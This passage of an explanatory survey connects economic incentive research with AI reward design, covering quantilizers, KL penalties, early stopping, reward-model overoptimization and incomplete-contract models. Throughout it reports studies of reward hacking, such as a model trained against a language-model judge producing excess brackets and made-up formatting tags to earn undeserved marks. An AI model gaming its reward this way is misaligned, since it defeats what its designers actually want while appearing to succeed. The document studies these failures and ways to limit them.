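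The researchers add that exam preparation in India may be close to ordinary good teaching. A hypothetical example shows why both points matter. Suppose a bonus leads a teacher to spend six hours a day on exam preparation and nothing else. If an hour of good teaching produces 1.25 times as much learning as an hour of exam preparation, the bonus increases learning if she would otherwise have done less than 4.8 hours of good teaching. If good teaching produces three times as much, the threshold falls to two hours.

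Teachers in Kenya were absent almost as often as those in India, and a Kenyan prize came to between 2 and 4 percent of a year's pay, so neither low effort alone nor the size of the reward can explain the contrast. The programs differed more in what they measured. A Kenyan school could gain a lot by getting students to turn up for a multiple-choice exam, whereas the Indian bonus depended on each student's progress on tests that included written answers and unfamiliar problems. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the true objective was probably smaller in India.

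Glewwe and colleagues consider another explanation, which runs against the usual advice. A small prize that depends on a whole school's average may justify only easy responses, such as an extra preparation session, while a stronger reward for each teacher's own results might justify the harder work of teaching better. They offer this as one possibility, along with differences in teacher training and in how the two studies measured learning. In Baker's model, a larger b increases every kind of effort in the same proportion, so this explanation needs a further assumption, such as a fixed amount of effort needed to change how one teaches.

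### Has a weaker incentive done better?

There is fairly strong evidence that people respond to partial measures in distorted ways. It is much harder to show that a weaker incentive served the true objective better. A researcher would have to try several incentive strengths in the same job, measure everything the employer values, and subtract the cost of the agents' effort. None of these studies does all three. Most compare one reward with no reward, so they can't show whether the best b lies between the two.

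The results from Kenya come closest to supporting no incentive at all. Schools without prizes had the same teacher attendance, homework and dropout rates, and similar scores on the exams that weren't tied to prizes, and they saved the cost of the prizes. But the estimates were imprecise, so the prizes may have had a benefit that the researchers couldn't detect.

The Indian trial, by contrast, favored the stronger incentive. A teacher who shares a bonus with her colleagues gains less from her own students' progress, so the group scheme had the weaker incentive. The two schemes did about equally well in the first year. After two years, students' scores in math and language were 0.28 standard deviations above the comparison group under individual bonuses and 0.15 under group bonuses, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also compared the bonuses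 with unconditional spending on two other groups of schools, which received an extra teacher or a cash grant. The bonuses produced more than twice the gain in scores and cost about a quarter less.

In the Chinese factories, too, the stronger incentive produced more defect-free output. Hong and colleagues did not calculate the surplus, which could have risen or fallen. The bonus raised pay by 40 percent for 16 percent more output, but the theory treats pay as a transfer and counts only the workers' effort as a cost. Since the workers chose to speed up, the extra effort can't have cost them more than the bonus they earned, and it may have cost them much less.

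Hong and colleagues review a few studies that compare the quality of work under different kinds of pay. In one, people doing data entry made fewer mistakes when they received a higher flat wage, but worked no faster. In another, a generous piece rate also improved quality, even though pay didn't depend on quality. In a third, workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage. Generous pay may improve quality whether it is a flat wage or a piece rate.

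Firms' choices of pay scheme offer indirect evidence. Wang and co-authors link the decline of piece rates in manufacturing to "modern manufacturing", in which firms make a greater variety of products to stricter standards of quality and delivery. This fits the theory, since piece rates become riskier as the work they don't reward becomes more valuable. But unless firms generally choose the right pay scheme, the decline isn't evidence that weaker incentives served those firms better. Safelite apparently hadn't chosen the right one, because its profits rose when it gave up hourly wages.

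## 2016–2022: Limits on how far training may push a proxy reward

Researchers can compare incentive strengths much more easily with a language model than in a workplace. They can train copies of one model from the same starting point, restrain each copy to a different degree, and score the results on a second measure not used in training. The first careful comparison of this kind came in 2022. By then, engineers had been restraining their models for several years, and theorists had proposed a more cautious method with a guarantee.

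### Choosing at random from the best few percent

An AI system told to make money on the stock market might find a trade that also causes a crash. If its objective doesn't mention crashes, a system that always picks the highest-scoring action will make that trade. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a system called a quantilizer, which instead picks at random from the best few percent of actions. She presented it at a workshop in 2016. The stock market example comes from *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work.

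A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every available action. These might reflect how often a human trader would make each trade. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its base probability. It imitates the trader when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it comes to choose the highest-scoring trade that the trader might ever make.

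Suppose each action also has a hidden cost, zero or more, that the proxy leaves out. Keeping only the top fraction q and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q. (An action that straddles the cutoff gains less.) So for every action,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × base probability

Multiplying both sides by the action's hidden cost and adding up over all actions gives

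expected hidden cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the expected hidden cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Each retained action is 100 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harms are. If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, this quantilizer will cause one at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 trades, while a maximizer might cause one every time. But if the traders do some other kind of harm once in 50 trades, 100 times that rate is more than 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit that harm.

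According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden harm scores higher. Since the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful, the limit has to hold even if all the harm comes from a single action, so no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under this rule by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to their limit until the total reaches 1.

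A smaller q raises the average proxy score but also raises the upper bound on the average hidden cost. Suppose, for example, that the proxy scores of human trades are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the hidden cost averages 2 points. The top fraction q of trades then has an average score of 100 − 50q and an average hidden cost of at most 2/q.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
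| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The best guarantee comes at q = 0.2. If the hidden cost averaged 8 points, the best guarantee would come at q = 0.4. Both figures assume the worst case, in which all the hidden cost falls on trades in the top fraction. If every trade had the same hidden cost, it would be 2 points at any q, and the smallest q would be best.

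MIRI's announcement lists several weaknesses of quantilization. The method depends heavily on the base distribution. It also works poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because the quantilizer may make the bad consequences more likely without preserving the good ones that used to offset them. The risk can also compound over repeated decisions. If a harm requires a particular sequence of three trades, and the quantilizer uses q = 0.1 for each, the harm can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

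*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers proxies that can also underrate actions. The quantilizer's guarantee then requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, the base distribution might do well only because of a few excellent actions with low scores, which a quantilizer would discard. If the proxy's errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution offers any guarantee.

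Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one task, a hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, but its true score depended on moving forward and staying up. In another, a car earned reward for being far to the right rather than finishing quickly. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximized the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores.

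The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A small q leaves few examples to learn from, since 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four.

### The KL penalty

The method that engineers adopted for language models sets no limit on how much more likely an answer can become. With the KL penalty, training maximizes

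average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

This idea, called KL control, came from earlier work on models that generate sequences. Natasha Jaques and co-authors used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 to train dialogue models from signs of what users liked. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They trained the model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. People picked the best of four outputs at a time.

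Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the model's answers, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the answers for which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, where people judged only the style of a passage, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy had learned from a great deal of ordinary writing, so its probabilities roughly measured qualities that the reward left out.

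Two training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and let β vary. At each step, the training program raised β by up to 2 percent if the divergence was above the target and lowered β by up to 2 percent if the divergence was below it.

With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. The summaries were less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. People preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, but not to a simple baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. This may be because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A KL penalty can do little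 about this kind of error, because the error was in the human judgments and the reward model had learned it correctly.

Another study of summarization, led by Stiennon in 2020, used the penalty for much the same purpose, and some later papers credit that study with introducing it.

### The best policy under a penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define a target distribution over the possible answers as

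target = reference × exp(proxy/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

proxy = β × ln(target/reference) + β × ln Z

Substituting this for the proxy turns the objective into

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second can't be positive, and it is zero only if the policy equals the target. The best policy is therefore the target itself:

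policy ∝ reference × exp(proxy/β)

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A plain answer has a true value of 0 and a proxy reward of 0, and a better answer scores 1 on both. The third answer is a trick with a true value of −2, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 3. The reference policy produces the trick only 1 percent of the time.

| β | Plain answer | Better answer | Trick | Average proxy | Average true value |
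| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.69 |

As β falls, the average proxy reward keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. A moderate penalty helps because the reference policy already produces the better answer often and the trick rarely. If it had produced the trick often, the penalty would have given little protection.

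The 2024 thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* offers another reason for the penalty and notes that the reasons for it were not widely understood. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answers, a failure called distribution collapse. The thesis interprets the solution above as Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is the prior belief about what a good answer looks like, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the updated belief. Preventing collapse would remain a reason for a penalty even if the reward were exact, as long as users wanted varied answers.

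The penalty doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee. At β = 0.5 the trick is 54 times as likely as under the reference policy, although the policy has moved only 1.97 nats. A quantilizer that moved equally far would have a q of about 0.14 and could make no answer more than 7.2 times as likely. The difference arises because, under the penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with any error in its score. Carey similarly warns that methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can lose an unlimited amount when the reward is wrong.

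### Stopping before the true score falls

Engineers can also limit training by ending it early. In ordinary machine learning, they often stop once a model's performance on held-out data no longer improves. With a learned reward, the proxy may still be rising at the best point to stop, so they need another measure of quality to find that point. Human ratings would work, but collecting enough of them throughout training is expensive.

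Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model defined the true objective. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

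They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a common algorithm called PPO, short for proximal policy optimization. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Best-of-n doesn't change the model at all, but its choices still form a new policy, with a KL divergence from the original of

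ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the model's original distribution. It can select an answer only if the model wrote it among the 100 samples, so it makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. It therefore has the same limit on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

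best-of-n: gold score = d × (u − w × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (u − w × ln d)

Here u and w are constants (renamed from the original) that depend on the proxy. A larger u means a larger gain from optimization, and a larger w means the gain runs out sooner. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

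Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, this is d = u/(2w), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is d = exp(u/w − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best stopping point. Reinforcement learning also needs more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how far different methods have optimized.

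Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The economists' distinction between a noisy measure and a distorted one helps explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy brings half a point of gold on average. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was not normally distributed or the proxies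 had another kind of error.

### Does a penalty do better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also trained models with KL penalties of different strengths. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, an effect they compare to early stopping. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score, so it widened the gap between the two. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

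Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Choosing when to stop therefore amounted to choosing d. In this setting, adding a penalty and stopping early both selected a point on the same curve.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the details of their training setup. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the runs with no KL penalty were somewhat constrained. The gold model was also a learned model of the same type as the proxies, and human judges might have disagreed with it about some answers.

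Later experiments on small models found a benefit from the penalty beyond that of early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions, all with early stopping. A separate AI model judged how often each trained model's answers beat a set of reference answers. The penalty raised this win rate from 44 to 53 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 22 to 28 percent for a model half that size. The researchers tried several values of β and reported the best, which favors the penalty somewhat, but a nine-point difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that a penalty only stops training sooner.

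The true score has also risen and then fallen with some training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly to favor the answers people preferred. These methods still implicitly optimize a KL-penalized objective, because the solution given above can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

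Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar test without a KL penalty. They trained a small model on one reward model and evaluated it with a larger one. With PPO, the evaluator's score peaked at a gain of 1.20, after the policy had moved about 27 nats. With GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, it peaked at 1.27, after about 39 nats. Across all nine methods, the peak came between 27 and 45 nats. An engineer who applied one method's KL limit to another could easily stop training too soon or too late.

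These peaks also show the best that early stopping could do, because the researchers could see the evaluator's whole curve and pick the highest point. A developer who uses a cheaper or noisier check to decide when to stop will usually do worse.

Too much caution also hurt performance in this test. Training the policy to do well under the worst reward function that was reasonably close to the learned one gave a peak of only 0.79, well below plain PPO. Wang and colleagues reached a peak of 1.43 with a method that considers the same range of reward functions but minimizes regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy for each reward function.

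### Reasoning models without a penalty

By 2025 some developers were training models on mathematical problems without a KL penalty. The reward often comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one. Unlike a learned reward model, such a program works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar solutions, so there is less reason to keep the policy near the reference.

The penalty is also a greater drawback in this kind of training, because developers want the model to find solutions it seldom produced before, and a KL penalty is largest when a rare answer becomes common. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it to make training more stable. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work by Yu and others as evidence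 that training can do without the penalty when rewards are verifiable, and conclude that its use should depend on the task.

Ackermann and colleagues tested how much the results of training depend on the reward. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, first with a program checking the answers and then with another small language model as the judge, which saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems the trained model solved.

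| Training | Program checks answers | Language model judges answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Leaving out the penalty did no harm with the program, and in a smaller model it raised accuracy from 44 to 52 percent. It ruined the model trained with the judge. In similar runs, the researchers saw models produce excess brackets and made-up formatting tags that earned undeserved high marks from the judge. The task was the same in both cases, so the results differed because the judge's reward was easier to exploit.

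Even a program that checks answers can reward the wrong thing, because developers usually add some reward for putting the answer in the required format so that the program can find it. Without restraint, the smaller model concentrated on the format, which was easier to get right, and solved fewer problems than a restrained model did. The effect was milder on a set of harder problems. After the first 250 training steps, an unrestrained model kept improving slightly on the easiest questions but got slightly worse on the hardest, where its accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. A change that small might be chance, although accuracy also fell in the three groups of intermediate difficulty.

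### Moving the reference policy

A KL penalty against a fixed reference policy limits how much a model can ever learn. To get around this, engineers can replace the reference policy with the current one after a certain number of steps, which resets the penalty to zero, and then continue training.

In theory, this should be no different from using a weaker penalty. If each round of training reaches its best policy, the first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(proxy/β), the second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after k rounds

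policy ∝ original reference × exp(k × proxy/β)

This is the solution for a single round with a penalty of β/k. For example, five rounds with β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as one long round with β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model providing the gold score, as in Gao's experiment. They compared fixed penalties of several strengths with a penalty that declined from β to β/2, β/3 and so on, and with resets every 200 steps. The declining penalty did noticeably better than a fixed one, and resets did better still. No fixed value of β matched resets. Resets and the equivalent weak penalty produced proxy rewards about as similar as the theory predicts, but resets produced a clearly higher gold score.

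They also compared resets with a fixed penalty in four models. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary rose from 62 to 78 percent in the first, from 69 to 76 percent in the second, and from 54 to 70 percent in the third. In the fourth, it stayed at about 82 percent.

The formula describes only where training ends if every round runs to completion. Ackermann and colleagues think the difference comes from the path training takes to get there. The gradient describes how a model's score changes as training adjusts its parameters. When it is large, a tiny adjustment changes the score a lot. They argue that sharp peaks in the score are often errors in the reward model, because the true quality of an answer seldom changes so abruptly. Late in each round, after the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate about the policy's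 answers. The next round then started from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

If this is right, engineers could drop the KL penalty and penalize large gradients directly, which Ackermann and colleagues call gradient regularization. At each step, the training program makes a small trial move along the gradient, recomputes the gradient there, and uses the difference to steer toward flatter regions. In one setup, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the model spent generating the answers for that update.

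Gradient regularization did best in both columns of the table above. In the instruction-following experiments, it raised the largest model's win rate to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the KL penalty. Resets did slightly better in one case, where the reward model was unusually accurate. The researchers did not tune the KL penalty for the math problems, so those figures may understate its performance. Their mathematical argument assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not, and gradient regularization gives no protection against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region. All the models tested were small.

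He and colleagues penalize divergence from both the original policy and the current one, which they prove is equivalent to a single penalty against a blend of the two. This blended reference shifts gradually as the current policy changes. In a helpfulness test judged by a larger language model, answers from standard PPO beat the original model's 81 percent of the time, while answers from the two versions with a blended reference did so 88 and 90 percent of the time.

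A drawback of a moving reference is that, after a reset, the reference policy has already been trained against the reward model. If the policy learned to exploit the reward model in the first round, the new reference does so too, and the KL penalty no longer discourages it.

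## 2018–2026: Reward functions treated as incomplete contracts

Ziegler and the other engineers who adopted KL penalties justified them with reasons from machine learning, such as keeping text coherent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield separately brought the economics of incentives into AI research in 2018, when they described a reward function as an incomplete contract.

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are usually impossible, because nobody can foresee every circumstance and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar obstacles in reward design. Designers overlook side effects, or they want something that no known technique can teach a machine to recognize. They may also leave gaps on purpose and plan to revise the reward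 later, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider misspecified rewards routine and largely unavoidable, and want researchers to look for the best imperfect reward function.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) acknowledges that an employee has interests of her own, while an AI system has only the goal its designer gives it. But once training begins, the system pursues the reward as written. If that reward differs from what the designer wants, the system and the designer are in conflict, much like an employee and an employer.

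### Paying less for speed

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model the advice that a designer should sometimes under-reward what is easy to measure, or leave it out of the reward. In their example, a designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has no reliable way to reward it for cooperating with other drivers. The designer may have to reduce the reward for arriving quickly so that the less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

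Suppose the car earns one point for each second it saves, and 20 points whenever a sensor registers that it let another driver merge. The sensor registers only one in ten of these merges, so letting a driver in earns 2 points on average. It also takes five seconds, which loses the car 5 points, so the car never does it. If the designer cuts the reward for speed to 0.3 points a second, the car loses only 1.5 points and starts letting drivers in. Halving both rewards instead would change nothing, because the car would lose 2.5 points to gain an average of 1.

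The advice is therefore about how much each thing in the reward counts relative to the others. A smaller bonus changes a teacher's behavior because she weighs it against the effort the work takes. In the car example, nothing offsets the reward, so its overall size makes no difference. A KL penalty would provide an offset.

The designer could also raise the reward for courtesy above 50 points. One argument for keeping rewards small is that a human driver would need extra pay for the risk in such a noisy measure. This doesn't apply to AI, because a program needs no pay for risk. But a larger reward might still teach the car to trigger the sensor without helping anyone.

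Leaving speed out of the reward altogether is like paying a fixed wage, which succeeds only if the agent does useful work without a bonus. A system that has learned only from its reward, such as the boat-racing program, has no other useful behavior to rely on.

### The vase in the robot's path

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield place most hope in another idea from contract law, the implied term. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would punish and count those actions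 as losses.

They also consider the economists' remedy of selling the firm to the agent, so that she bears all the consequences of her decisions. The AI counterpart is a broader reward. A system that tags photographs for a social network might be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage as well as for the tags.

Both proposals change what the reward covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest to restraint when they discuss other researchers' proposal to penalize a robot for its impact on its surroundings. They find it too crude, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. They never mention KL penalties or early stopping. Ziegler's experiments with GPT-2 came a year later.

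### When an omission becomes harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the harm from an incomplete reward mathematically. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world. Her true value V rises with each of them, but the robot maximizes a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

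In their example, a company recommends videos or posts to its users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. The company puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero.

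| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The company gains at first because it had too little revenue and engagement, but after the midpoint it loses, and it ends up worse off than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in any state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level.

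The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the feasible states with a value of at least u form a closed and bounded set.) If this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes V below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. If the condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete proxy without such harm.

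Diminishing returns are the main reason the condition would hold. Suppose two attributes, x and y, must add up to zero, the proxy is x, and the true value is V = −e^(−x) − e^(−y). V is −2 when both attributes are zero, and it falls to about −3 when x is 1, −20 when x is 3 and −148 when x is 5. But if V were 2x + y, every unit moved from y to x would add 1 to V, and the robot could pursue the incomplete proxy forever without doing harm.

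As in the multitask model, the problem arises because what the measure includes competes with what it omits. But this model has no equivalent of the incentive strength b. The robot optimizes completely whatever the size of its reward, so the designer can only restrict what the robot changes, revise the proxy or switch the robot off.

### Freezing, revising and switching off

If the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, since the designer may not be able to list the omitted attributes. Holding them fixed can also prevent all improvement. In the example above, the four attributes already use all the resources, so freezing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to raise revenue and engagement together.

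Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention work by Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed a large penalty on an AI system's impact. The penalty depends on the divergence between the likely states of the world with and without the system. It resembles a KL penalty but compares effects on the world rather than the probabilities of answers.

The second remedy is for the person to check the robot regularly and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain on the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes from omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the proxy.

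The person should then reward whichever attribute currently adds the most value per unit of resources. If each unit of an attribute is worth 1 and the resources it uses grow with the square of its level, the added value per unit of resources is 1 divided by twice the level. That is 0.5 for revenue at a level of 1, and about 0.07 for well-being at a level of 7. Rewarding revenue and engagement therefore makes her better off until all four attributes reach 5, when she should switch the robot off. This is a form of early stopping, because the proxy could still rise at that point. She must know how much she values each attribute, including the ones she left out of the proxy.

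Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy consists of the attributes that are most and least valuable to increase, and the robot freezes the rest. In the example, the robot first trades revenue against diversity until both are at 5, then does the same with engagement and well-being.

The NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) were mostly favorable, but according to the meta-review, one concern was whether the results apply to current systems. In the paper's model, a robot optimizes without limit, whereas engineers can stop a training run whenever they like.

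Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, limit the agent's capabilities. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. At the other extreme, an untrained humanoid robot would only fall over and lie there. They prove that the right limit on capability, between these extremes, both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

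### Effort drawn toward the evaluation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr and the 2018 paper but not Holmström and Milgrom. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, return to the 1991 model explicitly. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among several qualities of its work. The designer values each quality with a weight w, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality with a weight r. (In earlier formulas r stood for dislike of risk.) The agent behaves as if the weights were

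measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The rest of the behavior comes from the designer's goals, as far as the agent has absorbed them. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

They prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose, as long as each quality gets some effort. The evaluation adds weight only to the measured qualities, and the agent's total effort is fixed, so the extra effort on those qualities is taken from the unmeasured ones.

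Suppose two tasks are equally valuable but only one is measured, and w and r both equal 1. Each task produces the square root of the effort put into it, and total effort is 1. The agent then maximizes √e₁ + (1 − λ)√e₂, so the ratio of e₁ to e₂ is 1 to (1 − λ)².

| λ | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.34 |
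| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 1.09 |

Returns to effort diminish, so shifting effort away from the unmeasured task reduces value only slightly at first. At λ = 0.5, the designer loses only 5 percent of the best possible value, although the unmeasured task gets less than half the effort it should.

Wang and Huang recommend evaluating more qualities and training agents to absorb the designer's goals better, which lowers λ. They argue that each remedy makes the other more useful. They don't mention KL penalties or report an experiment, but they describe how researchers could run one.

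Their equations also support weakening the rewards, though they don't develop this remedy. If λ stays at 0.9 but r falls from 1 to 0.1, the split becomes 78/22 and the value rises from 1.09 to 1.35. At r = 0 the agent divides its effort exactly as the designer would. This is equivalent to the fixed wage in the 1991 model, and both assume that the agent will spend its whole budget usefully without a reward. The equations also treat the absorbed goals as independent of r. If the agent acquired those goals through the same rewards, weakening the rewards could weaken the goals too.

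Wang and Huang divide each quality's effective weight by w to get a "distortion index", and state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever r is below w. The two-task example contradicts this. With λ and r both at 0.5, the measured task has an index of 0.75 but gets 69 percent of the effort, because the unmeasured task's index is 0.5. A designer therefore has to compare the indexes with one another rather than with 1.

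They also argue that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools, because each tool adds qualities to check and so do many pairs of tools. If each tool adds one quality and one pair in five adds another, ten tools have 19 qualities and 100 tools have 1,090. An evaluation that covers one quality per tool then covers 53 percent of the qualities with ten tools but only 9 percent with 100. But lower coverage doesn't always mean greater loss. When the square-root example is extended to many equally valuable qualities, with λ = 0.9 and r = 1, the agent achieves 77 percent of the best value if the evaluation covers half the qualities and 58 percent if it covers a tenth. If it covers one in a hundred, the agent achieves 77 percent again, because it shifts less of its effort to the few qualities that are measured.

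### Exaggerating the reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper closest to both literatures, recommends stronger rewards in some cases. It models a designer who chooses a reward knowing that a language model will respond to it under a KL penalty. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits first and the other makes its best response.

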